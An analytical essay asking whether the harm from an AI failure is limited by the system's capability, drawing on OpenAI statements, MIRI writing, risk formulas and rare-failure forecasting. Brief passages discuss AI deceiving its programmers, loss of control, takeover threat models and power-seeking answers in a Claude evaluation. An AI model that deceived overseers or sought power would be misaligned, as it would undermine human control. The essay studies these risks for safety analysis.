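# Whether the harm an AI failure causes is limited by the system's capability

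## The assumption and the argument that rests on it

Iterative deployment is the practice of putting AI systems into public use one after another, each somewhat stronger than the last, and using the experience to make the next one safer. Its defenders point out that nobody can foresee every way in which a new technology will go wrong. Better, they hold, to meet the problems early, while the systems are too weak to do much damage. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

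1. Early AI systems are weak.
2. When a weak system fails, it does limited damage.
3. People can survive limited damage and learn from it.
4. So releasing systems step by step, from weak to strong, is a safe way to learn how to handle the strong ones.

Critics mostly attack the third step, asking whether lessons from weak systems will hold for strong ones. The second step gets far less attention, perhaps because it seems obvious that a system that can't do much can't do much harm. But "can't do much" may mean that a system has little skill or that it has access to very little, and a system can have one of these limits without the other.

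*Capability* is what a system can do when someone sets it a task and gives it the means. *Granted power* is the tools, permissions, connections and authority that people actually give it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw a similar distinction between capability and power. A timer that opens a valve at six o'clock has the same capability on a garden hose as in a chemical plant, but it has far more granted power in the plant. A *weak system* is one that cannot plan, search or adapt its way to a harmful outcome. The timer is the extreme case, simple automation with no intelligence. A *failure* is behaviour that the developer or deployer did not intend and would have prevented. In these terms, the second step is the *capability-limit claim* that the harm a system's failure causes cannot exceed a level set by the system's capability.

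### OpenAI's version

OpenAI gave a full version of the argument in a 2023 statement on artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it meant AI systems generally smarter than humans. It proposed to keep "deploying less powerful versions of the technology" so that the world would seldom have only one chance to get things right. It argued that a gradual transition would give people and institutions time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and write regulation, and would let society work out what it wants "while the stakes are relatively low". OpenAI also favored learning by doing because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far, which made planning in a vacuum very difficult.

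The statement contains no separate argument that the stakes are low. The reader has to infer "low stakes" from "less powerful", most naturally by assuming that a system's capability limits the harm it can cause. However, "relatively" only compares early systems with later ones, and OpenAI said it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and dangers shifted. The dangers it listed were malicious users, social and economic disruption, and an unsafe race between developers. How bad each of these gets depends partly on things outside the model, such as who uses it and what competitors do.

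OpenAI returned to the subject in *How we think about safety and alignment*, a web page from early 2025 that contrasted two pictures of progress. In the discontinuous picture, AI jumps at some moment from solving toy problems to changing the world. Developers can only rehearse for that moment, so they treat present systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". In the continuous picture, which OpenAI now accepted, the first AGI is one point along a series of increasingly useful systems, and the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

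Here OpenAI came close to stating the capability-limit claim outright: "The more power the AI has, the bigger potential consequences are." But "power" could mean either ability or control over things in the world. Some of the precautions OpenAI had in mind for riskier models suit the second meaning better, such as deploying a model only in constrained environments, deploying it only to trusted users, or releasing a tool the AI had developed instead of the AI itself. These precautions don't make the model less capable, so they help only if harm also depends on something else.

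### The dispute over GPT-2

OpenAI's example of outsized caution was its treatment of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that could write a few coherent paragraphs before drifting into nonsense. The company said it had at first withheld the model over fears of malicious use. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had taken part in the discussions about the release and publicly objected to this account. Nolan (2025) reported his objections in the Fortune article *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. Brundage wrote that the GPT-2 release was entirely consistent with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it, because OpenAI released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step. He said none of the caution was based on thinking of AGI as discontinuous. He also suspected that the new account shifted the burden of proof, so that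 anyone with a concern would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before the company acted.

The record supports Brundage on the sequence of events. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the episode, already describes staged release as a way to leave time between models for weighing risks and benefits. *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation About Publication Norms in the AI Research Community*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that OpenAI released a small version with the first announcement in February, a medium one in May, a large one in August and the largest in November. OpenAI kept the plan open to revision along the way, writing in *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the large version, could still change what it did with the largest.

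OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, which announced the final step of the model's release, lists what the company had learned. Researchers at Cornell had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten. The medium model scored 6.07, the large one 6.72 and the largest 6.91, and the small difference between the last two made OpenAI more willing to release the largest. A group at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could retrain the model to produce propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the largest model's output, which the company thought too low to rely on alone. The company had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This process was iterative deployment, though OpenAI didn't call it that. The release notes can't show whether some people at OpenAI also privately expected a sudden jump to AGI.

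The episode matters here mostly because OpenAI, looking back, called the caution outsized relative to GPT-2's apparent power. That judgment assumes that the right amount of caution depends on how powerful a system is, which is an application of the claim that capability limits harm. The apparent lack of harm from GPT-2 fits the claim but is a poor test of it, because GPT-2 was weak and had also been granted very little power. It produced text and operated nothing. Either fact could explain the lack of harm. OpenAI also conceded that it could not be aware of every threat.

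Two outside critics whom Nolan interviewed disputed different steps of the argument. Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, said that iterative deployment works best when releases are very frequent and differ only slightly, and he doubted that OpenAI's would be. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, warned that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful capabilities before anyone has fully mitigated them. His objection bears more directly on the capability-limit claim, because he does not assume that testing on the public will do little harm.

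### Pessimists who accept the claim

The people most afraid of AI often share the assumption that early failures do little harm. The leading writers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group, expect superhuman AI to kill everyone if anyone builds it soon. Yet in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky allows that developers can gather all sorts of information from "less powerful systems that will not kill us if we screw up operating them". He calls such systems "passively safe", meaning that they are harmless because they are weak, whether or not anybody has got their goals right. His example of passive safety is a sponge, which he contrasts with a nuclear core, where engineers must actively maintain the properties that prevent a meltdown.

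Yudkowsky disputes the argument that rests on this assumption because he thinks many of the problems of superhuman AI will not appear at passively safe levels. For example, a system will not behave well in order to deceive its programmers until it is clever enough to think of doing so. He argues that whatever developers learn under safe conditions must therefore carry over, on the first try, to conditions where an error is fatal. He also argues that no system weak enough to be passively safe could stop someone else from building a dangerous one later.

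The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, draws the same line between weak and strong systems. In *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?* they consider an AI with no robots or laboratory that would only talk politicians into banning dangerous AI. They argue that superhuman persuasion would require general reasoning and detailed models of human beings, which the system could use for any other end. In their view, withholding tools gives poor protection against a strong system, while a system's weakness gives good protection. They may well be right about strong systems, but that would not show that a weak one is harmless whatever tools it has.

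Their version of the claim is also narrower than the argument for step-by-step release requires. Yudkowsky has in mind a failure that kills everybody. On his account, humanity could still learn from a failure that killed some thousands of people, because plenty of survivors would be left to study it. But step-by-step release is supposed to be a "safe way to learn", which requires that its failures not kill thousands of people either.

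Later exchanges have followed the same pattern. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, by a single author, objects that "continuous" progress, in forecasting, means progress that fits the existing trend, not slow progress, and that a predictable upheaval isn't necessarily safe. In the discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, an alignment researcher expected to see "multiple failures along the way that are growing in magnitude" well before any catastrophe. Such failures could serve as warning shots, harmful events short of catastrophe that make people act against a larger danger. Opponents replied that only a system really able to take over can decisively test the safeguards. The two sides disagreed about whether lessons from earlier failures would apply to such a system, but neither made much of the possibility that a very weak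 system might do very large harm.

### A paradox built on the same premise

From the idea that failures get worse as AI gets stronger, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) derive the conclusion that nobody should provide AI safety measures. *AI Safety* uses the example of a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk. Chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so she might die instead of breaking a few bones. The argument about AI has four premises. *Certain Failure* states that a safety failure will eventually occur. *Getting Worse* states that the more powerful you expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse you should expect the world to be. *Comparison* states that safety measures delay the first failure, and so raise the level of power at which you should expect it. *Common Decency* forbids doing what you expect to make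 things worse. The paper presents the argument as a puzzle and asks anyone who dislikes the conclusion to say which premise they would give up. Optimists reject Certain Failure because they think safety can improve faster than danger grows. Others reject Getting Worse because they would limit the damage a failure does. Still others look beyond the first failure, for example to what people might learn from it. The paper replies that the same reasoning applies to every later climb, so anyone who relies on learning must explain why many climbs differ from one.

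The paradox and the case for iterative deployment lead to opposite policies on safety work, yet both depend on early failures being the less harmful ones. Getting Worse is the more modest assumption, since it concerns expected harm and could hold despite an occasional disaster from a weak system. Even so, two details in the paper fit badly with the idea that early failures do little harm. In a footnote, Cappelen and colleagues define an AI failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, though they allow that other definitions would work. On that definition, the first failure is already a catastrophe. They also argue that safety will struggle to keep pace with danger because safety takes precision and damage does not: "Just the random exertion of powerful causal capacities will do lots of damage." If random exertion is enough, a system can do great harm without skill,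 using causal capacities that people give it.

### The rival account, and why ordinary software is evidence

Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, tie the limit to what a system controls rather than to its capability. They wrote that the harm from the AI of their day was "limited to power that we put directly in their control". Their method for assessing a system therefore starts with a list of the things its output can affect, such as a valve, the flow through it and the chemical reaction downstream. For each one, the analyst imagines that a hostile human has seized the AI component and is trying to do as much damage as possible. The damage that person could do serves as a cap on the harm. Because the imagined human supplies the cunning, the cap does not depend on the system's own intelligence.

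Williams and Yampolskiy expect real accidents to do far less damage than the cap allows, since most failures involve no malice. They also admit that the cap is hard to estimate. For a component that controls cooling at a nuclear plant, one analyst might put the worst case at a lost day of production, because a backup system would take over. Another might suppose that the backup fails too and the core is lost, and a third that containment also fails and a meltdown harms millions. These estimates differ even though the component's capability is the same in each. Williams and Yampolskiy make an exception for AGI, which they thought might escape any confinement, so their account is an alternative to the capability-limit claim only for systems well short of AGI.

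The two accounts have different implications for systems with almost no capability and a great deal of granted power. The failures of such systems should stay small if capability sets the limit, but they can be enormous if granted power sets it. Ordinary software provides many cases to check, because people have connected simple programs to machines, markets and public offices for decades. These programs are not AI, but they are relevant because they are at the very bottom of the scale of capability. If a program with no intelligence can do great damage, then a lack of intelligence cannot guarantee that damage stays small. One clear case is enough to refute the claim that capability strictly limits harm, but it would not show how often weak systems do great harm, or whether a more capable system with the same access would do worse.

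A defender of the claim might answer that people trust conventional software with more than they would an unreliable chatbot, so the software's record is a poor guide to the chatbot's. That may be true, but then the chatbot's failures stay small because people are reluctant to give it power, and they can lose that reluctance without the chatbot becoming any more capable.

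## What it would mean for capability to limit harm

The capability-limit claim sounds like a single proposition, but someone who relies on it could mean any of three things:

- On the *single-failure reading*, no one failure of a weak system does great harm.
- On the *total-harm reading*, the harm from one flaw in a weak system is small even when added up over every use in which the flaw shows.
- On the *same-position reading*, if a weak and a strong system had the same tools and permissions, and the same people depended on them, the strong system's worst failure would be worse.

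The total-harm reading is stronger than the single-failure reading. If the total harm from a flaw is small, the harm from each failure must be small too, but many minor failures can add up to a great deal of harm. Disaster researchers make a similar distinction. PreventionWeb's *Disaster risk*, a page on a United Nations site, uses "intensive risk" for rare, high-impact events, such as large earthquakes, and "extensive risk" for frequent local losses that often stay hidden. Small floods can add up to large losses even in a country that never has an earthquake.

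The same-position reading only compares two systems, so it can be true however much harm the weaker one does. Suppose the timer that opens a valve in a chemical plant can stick and cause an explosion that kills 200 people, while a strong controller that went wrong in its place could kill 2,000 by silencing the alarms first and waiting for the change of shift. The same-position reading is true of this plant, but the other two are false because 200 deaths from a stuck timer is already great harm.

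The same-position reading is the easiest of the three to believe, but it doesn't support the argument that step-by-step release is a safe way to learn. That argument holds only if the harm from weak systems has a limit low enough for people to survive and recover. A weak system could do more damage than people can bear even if a strong one in the same position would have done worse.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

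Disaster researchers do not explain losses by the force of an event alone. UNDRR's *Disaster risk* (2017), the official definition from the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, treats potential losses as a function of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity. PreventionWeb gives a shorter formula:

$$\text{Risk} = \text{Hazard} \times \text{Exposure} \times \text{Vulnerability}$$

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) applies the same formula to AI. A hazard is something with the potential to cause harm. Exposure is the extent to which people, property or other systems are subject to the hazard, and vulnerability is how susceptible they are to damage from it. In one of the paper's examples, a chemical leak, the plant's owners can reduce the hazard by using less dangerous chemicals, exposure by building far from where people live, and vulnerability by giving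 workers protective clothing. None of these measures changes the capability of the plant's control software.

An earlier paper, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), illustrates a similar breakdown with a wet floor. The risk falls if a fan dries the floor faster or if people heed the warning signs and stay off it. People can break bones on a wet floor even though it has no capability.

Capability is one part of the hazard term, along with whatever the system controls. Exposure and vulnerability depend mostly on the system's surroundings. The claim that low capability keeps harm low therefore means that one part of the hazard term keeps the product of all three terms small, however large the other factors become. That could be true if low capability brought the hazard close to zero, or if something else kept exposure and vulnerability small.

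The formula is a guide to thinking and can't produce a figure. Hendrycks and Mazeika say the multiplication sign "merely indicates interaction". In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) go further and object to multiplying capability, autonomy, access and other factors in every case, because different kinds of disaster depend on these factors in different ways. They also note that fairly limited systems can be hard to control once people deploy them widely enough or connect them to consequential decisions.

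Hendrycks and Mazeika add one more term, dividing the product by people's ability to cope with an accident or recover from it. They suggest that this ability may be zero if humanity loses control of a strong AI. With a weak system it is usually well above zero, since the system will not resist being switched off. This is an advantage of starting with weak systems, but it mostly limits what happens after people notice the failure, and switching off the valve timer does not undo the explosion. The ability to cope also varies between victims, so a loss that a bank would easily absorb could ruin a household.

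### Total harm as a sum

Writing harm out use by use makes it easier to see where capability enters. Safety engineers commonly define risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) quotes this definition from an international standard, ISO/IEC Guide 51, and applies it to AI. Suppose that people use a system $N$ times. Let $p_i$ be the chance that it fails on use number $i$, and let $s_i$ be the severity of the harm if it does. The expected total harm is then

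$$H = \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i s_i$$

If every use is alike, this reduces to $H = Nps$, the number of uses times the failure rate times the severity. If uses differ, multiplying the averages can mislead. A program that screens benefit claims might make most of its mistakes on unusual households, and those might also be the households that can least afford a mistake. The expected harm is then higher than the average failure rate and the average severity would suggest. In symbols, with bars for averages,

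$$H = N\left(\bar{p}\,\bar{s} + \mathrm{cov}(p,s)\right)$$

where the covariance is positive when the system tends to fail where failure costs most.

The three readings correspond to different parts of the sum. Under the single-failure reading, no $s_i$ is large for a weak system. Under the total-harm reading, a weak system's $H$ is small when the sum runs over the uses that a given flaw affects. Under the same-position reading, replacing a weak system with a strong one in the same list of uses raises the largest possible $s_i$. This reading doesn't constrain $p_i$, so a strong system could have a worse worst case and still do less harm on average.

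Capability affects the sum in three ways, not all in the same direction. It usually lowers $p_i$, because a better system makes fewer mistakes at a given task. It may raise $s_i$, because a system that can steer can choose actions that lead to a harmful outcome and work around obstacles. It also changes which uses appear in the sum, because people give more work, and more important work, to systems that impress them.

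Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, expect this last effect to grow. They see economic and strategic pressure to put more advanced systems into complex, high-stakes settings and to give them wider access there. This can outweigh an improvement in reliability. Suppose a new version of a program fails a tenth as often as the old one, and people respond by using it for twenty times as many jobs of the same kind. The expected harm doubles. If each failure also does three times as much harm on average, the expected harm rises sixfold.

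### Power and affordances

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that intelligence is the wrong property for judging what AI will do to the world. They separate capability from power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". Their example is that modern humans differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, yet can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools.

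Narayanan and Kapoor use the distinction to explain where they disagree with people who fear superintelligence. Both sides worry that AI systems could gain more and more power as they become more capable, and that humans could lose control as a result. Those who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can keep a very capable system from gaining power, so they concentrate on giving powerful systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead focus on preventing capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power.

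If a capable system can have little power, an incapable one can have a lot. They come close to this case when they imagine an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and accept that its misbehaviour might destroy data on a catastrophic scale. The agent would not need to be clever to do this, because a faulty deletion command would be enough if every device obeyed it.

People do not always keep weak systems away from important work. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting their behaviour, including predictions of criminal risk and child maltreatment. Most rely on simple statistical techniques that are decades old. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this largely to safety, because complex models are harder to check before use. Their explanation makes sense, but it means that people sometimes give a system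 authority over others' lives partly because it is simple.

A later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, says that many of the limits on the power of AI systems are, and should be, external to those systems. It presents this as reassuring, since an AI cannot remove an external limit simply by improving its own design. This is less reassuring for a weak system, because an external limit can disappear without the system becoming any more capable.

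Power in their sense is broader than granted power because it includes whatever a system acquires for itself. For weak systems the two are nearly the same, because a program that cannot plan has few ways to gain access that nobody gave it. Programs that copy themselves are a partial exception.

Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, offer a more detailed vocabulary in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, written for auditors who judge whether a system is safe to deploy. Its central term is *affordances*, the resources and opportunities a system has for influencing the world. Affordances include internet access and the number of people the system interacts with, though this discussion counts the number of people separately as exposure.

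Sharkey and colleagues then distinguish three kinds of capability. A system's *absolute capabilities* are everything it could do given any possible affordances. Its *contextual capabilities* are what it could do with the affordances it has now. Its *reachable capabilities* also include what it could do with affordances it might obtain from its current situation. A chatbot that is stored but not running has the absolute capability to hold a conversation, but not the contextual one. A language model that cannot add two six-digit numbers still has the reachable capability to do so if it can browse the web and find a calculator.

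Capability here means absolute capability. Sharkey and colleagues call absolute capabilities and affordances "orthogonal", meaning that either can change while the other stays the same, and they recommend closer auditing as either one grows. They would therefore have auditors review a decision to give a system new affordances even when the system itself is unchanged. Reachable capabilities help explain why the same-position reading is plausible, because if two systems start with identical access, the stronger one can usually use it to gain more access.

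Stix and colleagues, also at Apollo Research, separate affordances from permissions. An office assistant's connection to the company's email server is an affordance, while its authorisation to read messages but do nothing else is a permission. They also point out that a "pure malfunction" could trigger a disaster even if the AI doesn't have the wrong goals. They expect such malfunctions to happen occasionally even if researchers solve the problem of giving AI the right goals. All failures of simple automation, such as a timer, are of this kind because these systems have no goals.

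Some writers use "capability" to cover both a system's skills and the power people have granted it. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), which proposes a framework for governing AI agents, holds that systems with more capabilities are "inherently riskier". Its examples of capabilities include executing code and altering an agent's permissions. But an agent can execute code only if someone has given it a machine to run the code on, so part of what the framework counts as capability is granted power in the sense used here. With this wider meaning, the claim that capability limits harm is much easier to defend but much less useful, because to tell that a system is weak, developers also have to know what everyone has connected it to.

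Lawmakers also have to choose whether to measure capability or exposure. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares two European Union laws. The AI Act uses a rough measure of capability. It presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so may pose a systemic risk, if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The Digital Services Act uses a measure of exposure, putting its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. Hacker and colleagues warn that relying on the computing threshold could lead regulators to overlook smaller systems built deep into critical infrastructure and to worry about large models that few institutions depend on.

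### One classifier in three jobs

*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for the US National Science Foundation, records a consensus among participants that the same action can be a minor inconvenience in one context and a catastrophic failure in another. A robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than one that spills it in the home of a person who needs assistance.

Suppose people use a classifier, a program that sorts each input into one of two groups, a million times a year. It gets one input in a hundred wrong, so it makes 10,000 mistakes a year. All the figures here are invented. If the classifier sorts holiday photos, each mistake wastes ten seconds of somebody's time. If it approves or refuses benefit claims, half of its mistakes are wrongful refusals, and each of these costs a family $1,800 before an appeal succeeds. If it decides whether a hospital pump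 should give a patient the next dose of a drug, one in a hundred of its mistakes is fatal.

| Job | Mistakes a year | Harm | Yearly total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting holiday photos | 10,000 | 10 seconds per mistake | About 28 hours of annoyance |
| Screening benefit claims | 10,000 | $1,800 for each of 5,000 wrongful refusals | $9 million lost by families |
| Controlling a drug pump | 10,000 | One death per 100 mistakes | 100 deaths |

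The program, its error rate and the number of uses are the same in every row. Making the classifier ten times more accurate would cut deaths from the pump to 10 a year, but that is still far more harm than a photo sorter would do by putting every picture in the wrong folder.

Changes outside the classifier can affect the harm just as much. If a nurse reviews each decision and catches 95 of every 100 mistakes, deaths fall from 100 to 5. If ten times as many wards install the pump without this review, deaths rise to 1,000. In the benefits example, the harm also depends on how vulnerable the claimant is. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) lists economic conditions and education among the attributes that make people more susceptible to harm from AI. A claimant with savings can wait for the appeal, but one without savings may lose their home in the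 meantime, and the harm is then greater than $1,800.

The pump also shows the difference between two of the readings. Each mistake affects one patient, so someone who reserves "great harm" for events that kill many people at once could say that the single-failure reading is true of the pump. But a hundred deaths a year from one flaw is hard to reconcile with the total-harm reading.

The example is artificial because error rates depend on the task, and no real program would score exactly 99% on beach photos, benefit claims and drug doses alike. A hospital would also demand far better than 99% from a pump, but if it didn't, nothing about the classifier would limit the number of deaths.

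### A random number generator wired to a weapon

A more extreme case removes capability almost entirely. Suppose that engineers test a missile console by feeding it random numbers. Once a minute a generator produces a whole number between one and a million, and one of those numbers happens to be the launch code. This is harmless while the console has no connection to the missile. Then a technician restores the connection and forgets about the generator. There are 525,600 minutes in a year, so the chance of a launch within the year is

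$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{525{,}600} \approx 0.41$$

and the missile is aimed at a city.

The generator is weak by any standard. It cannot plan, search or adapt, and it takes nothing in the world into account. The launch is a failure under the definition used here because nobody intended it and the engineers would have prevented it. If they had connected the generator on purpose, as a gamble, the launch would count as misuse instead of failure. In both cases, all of the destructive force comes from granted power.

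The case also reveals a gap in how Sharkey and colleagues define "behaviours" for auditing. They restrict the term to outputs that could be useful to the system or its user, which excludes the random outputs of an untrained system. That restriction is sensible for assessing advanced AI, but taken literally it means the generator's output is not a behaviour, even though it destroys a city. Their rule about affordances would handle the case better, because an auditor who had to approve the connection to the missile could have refused.

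The single-failure and total-harm readings are both false of the generator, but the same-position reading still holds. A strong system at the same console could launch at once, or wait until the streets were fullest. Yet the difference between its worst case and the generator's is fairly small, because the console offers only one missile and one target. Williams and Yampolskiy's method, which imagines a hostile human in the system's place, would set an upper limit on the damage here, and a stream of random numbers can cause almost that much.

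Many people will feel that this is a trick. They may say that the technician destroyed the city, or that the engineers who let a live launch code into the test did, and that the random number generator is no more to blame than a coin is for a lost bet.

This seems right as a view about blame. The engineers and the technician should answer for what happened, and the generator's manufacturer may have done nothing wrong. But the capability-limit claim is supposed to support a prediction about how much damage will follow if developers release weak systems and people use them, and the city is destroyed whoever is at fault. If a developer says a system is harmless as long as nobody connects it to anything dangerous, the system's safety depends on other people's conduct, and the developer needs evidence about that conduct.

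The objection raises a fair question about which harm to count. If the technician would have left some other faulty device on the line anyway, the generator added nothing to the harm. Likewise, releasing an AI system adds only the harm that would not have happened without it. Estimating that harm requires knowing what people connect new systems to and what they would have used instead, which can't be learned by testing the system on its own.

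## Small failure rates across very many uses

The main difficulty for the total-harm reading of the capability-limit claim is the number of uses. In the formula $H = Nps$, the expected number of failures is the number of uses times the failure rate, $Np$, which can be large even when $p$ is tiny. Even a system with no skill can reach a large $N$ if it is cheap and popular. A program that fails once in a million uses will seem flawless to nearly everyone who relies on it, but over a billion uses it should fail about 1,000 times. Whether that is great harm depends on how much harm each failure does. A thousand misspelled names are a nuisance, but wrongly telling a thousand people that their chest pain can wait is a disaster, even if hardly anyone outside their families learns of any one case. The same multiplication applies to wrongful official decisions made in bulk, and the expected number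 of failures is the same if they all happen at once.

### What clean tests can rule out

Developers test their products on a far smaller scale than the public uses them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that a typical evaluation contains hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day.

Suppose a developer runs $n$ independent tests, drawn from the same mix of inputs as real use, and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on the rate is the value of $p$ at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

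$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a system passes 10,000 tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a billion uses would produce 300,000 failures. The true rate could also be zero, but lowering the upper limit to 1,000 failures in a billion uses would take 3 million tests without a failure.

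Much larger samples have the same problem. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 samples of real traffic from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 model. Assuming that their audit would notice any kind that appeared at least ten times, they could rule out only kinds more common than about 2.9 in 100,000. A kind just below that rate could occur 28,000 times in a billion responses. They also give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A sample of a million would have about a 10% chance of containing it, yet it would occur about 100 times in a billion conversations.

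The $3/n$ rule also assumes that testers recognise a failure when they see one. That assumption failed badly in one of the cases below.

### Forecasting failures that tests have not produced

Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, try to learn more from a small test by measuring how close each query came to causing a failure. A model that refuses a dangerous request might comply one time in 10,000 if someone sent the same request repeatedly. A query's *elicitation probability*, written here as $q$, is the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. Researchers can estimate $q$ by sampling many responses to the query. For a specific output, they can calculate it directly from the probabilities that the model assigns to each piece of text.

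The forecast then takes five steps:

1. Measure $q$ for every query in the test set.
2. Convert each $q$ into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln q)$. Riskier queries get higher scores.
3. Keep the ten highest scores, since most of the danger in a large deployment comes from the few worst queries.
4. Fit a straight line to them. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes, implies that the top end of many distributions takes one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the shape called Gumbel. If $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries that score above $\psi$, this means that $\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$ for high scores.
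5. Extend the line. The worst of $n$ queries should score about as high as the level that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Setting $S = 1/n$ gives $\psi_n = -(\ln n + b)/a$, and reversing step 2 turns that score back into a probability.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$ and the worst in 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line stays straight, it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in queries, to about 2.7 at 10,000 queries and 1.8 at 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries should then fail about 1.7% of the time, although no query in the test failed more than about once in 10,000 tries.

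To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then used small batches of queries to forecast the worst query in much larger batches. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, including test sets as small as 100 queries, 72% were. The average error across settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250. If the 72% and the average error describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must typically have been off by a factor of thousands.

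The direction of an error also matters, because a forecast that is too low gives developers false confidence. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one of $n$ queries, each sent once, would produce the harmful output. This chance could be high even when each query was very unlikely to succeed, which is the multiplication argument applied to a single model. In a test without attackers, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models, 100,000 sets of background instructions for ordinary jobs such as sales or medicine. They then asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer was, for example, to seek power. Forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for forecasts using the bell curve. However, a model's multiple-choice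 answers may not match what it does in practice.

These results cover deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test. Forecasting from 1,000 test queries to a billion uses would extend the line by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at that scale, but nobody has checked. They also assume that the queries people send after release resemble the ones in the test. A follow-up, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), used 30% of a set of 7,725 queries to forecast risks in the other 70% and found a close match. The second group was little more than twice the size of the first, so the result is weak evidence that forecasts hold across a large jump in scale.

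### Vulnerable users and failed responses

The best-known figures on rare events at scale come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), which estimates the share of weekly ChatGPT users who show possible signs of serious distress. Earlier that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* multiplied that number by the estimated share of users showing possible signs of psychosis or mania, and the other rows are calculated the same way.

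| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap because one person can show more than one sign. OpenAI said that these are initial estimates that might change significantly, and that its detection system has to tolerate some false alarms to catch enough real cases.

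These are counts of exposed people, many of them highly vulnerable, not counts of failures. Many of these people would have been in distress even if ChatGPT had never existed, and the model may have answered most of them well. Estimating the number of failures requires knowing how often the model responds badly.

OpenAI's published test results for GPT-5 can't be used to estimate how many failures occur each week in real use. On an automated test of more than 1,000 conversations about self-harm and suicide, the updated model behaved as desired 91% of the time. Multiplying the remaining 9% by 1.2 million people would give 108,000 failures a week, but OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to provoke bad responses. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that error rates on such tests do not represent average traffic. The test also had several conditions, so some of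 the failing responses may have fallen only slightly short.

Williams and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 gave unsafe responses to 1.3% of OpenAI's hard prompts about self-harm. In real traffic, automated graders found such responses in 3.7 of every 100,000 turns, a rate about 350 times lower. Most of the gap probably arises because the second rate covers all conversations, including those unrelated to self-harm. The two rates can also move in opposite directions. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, unsafe responses about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on the hard prompts but fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 turns in real traffic.

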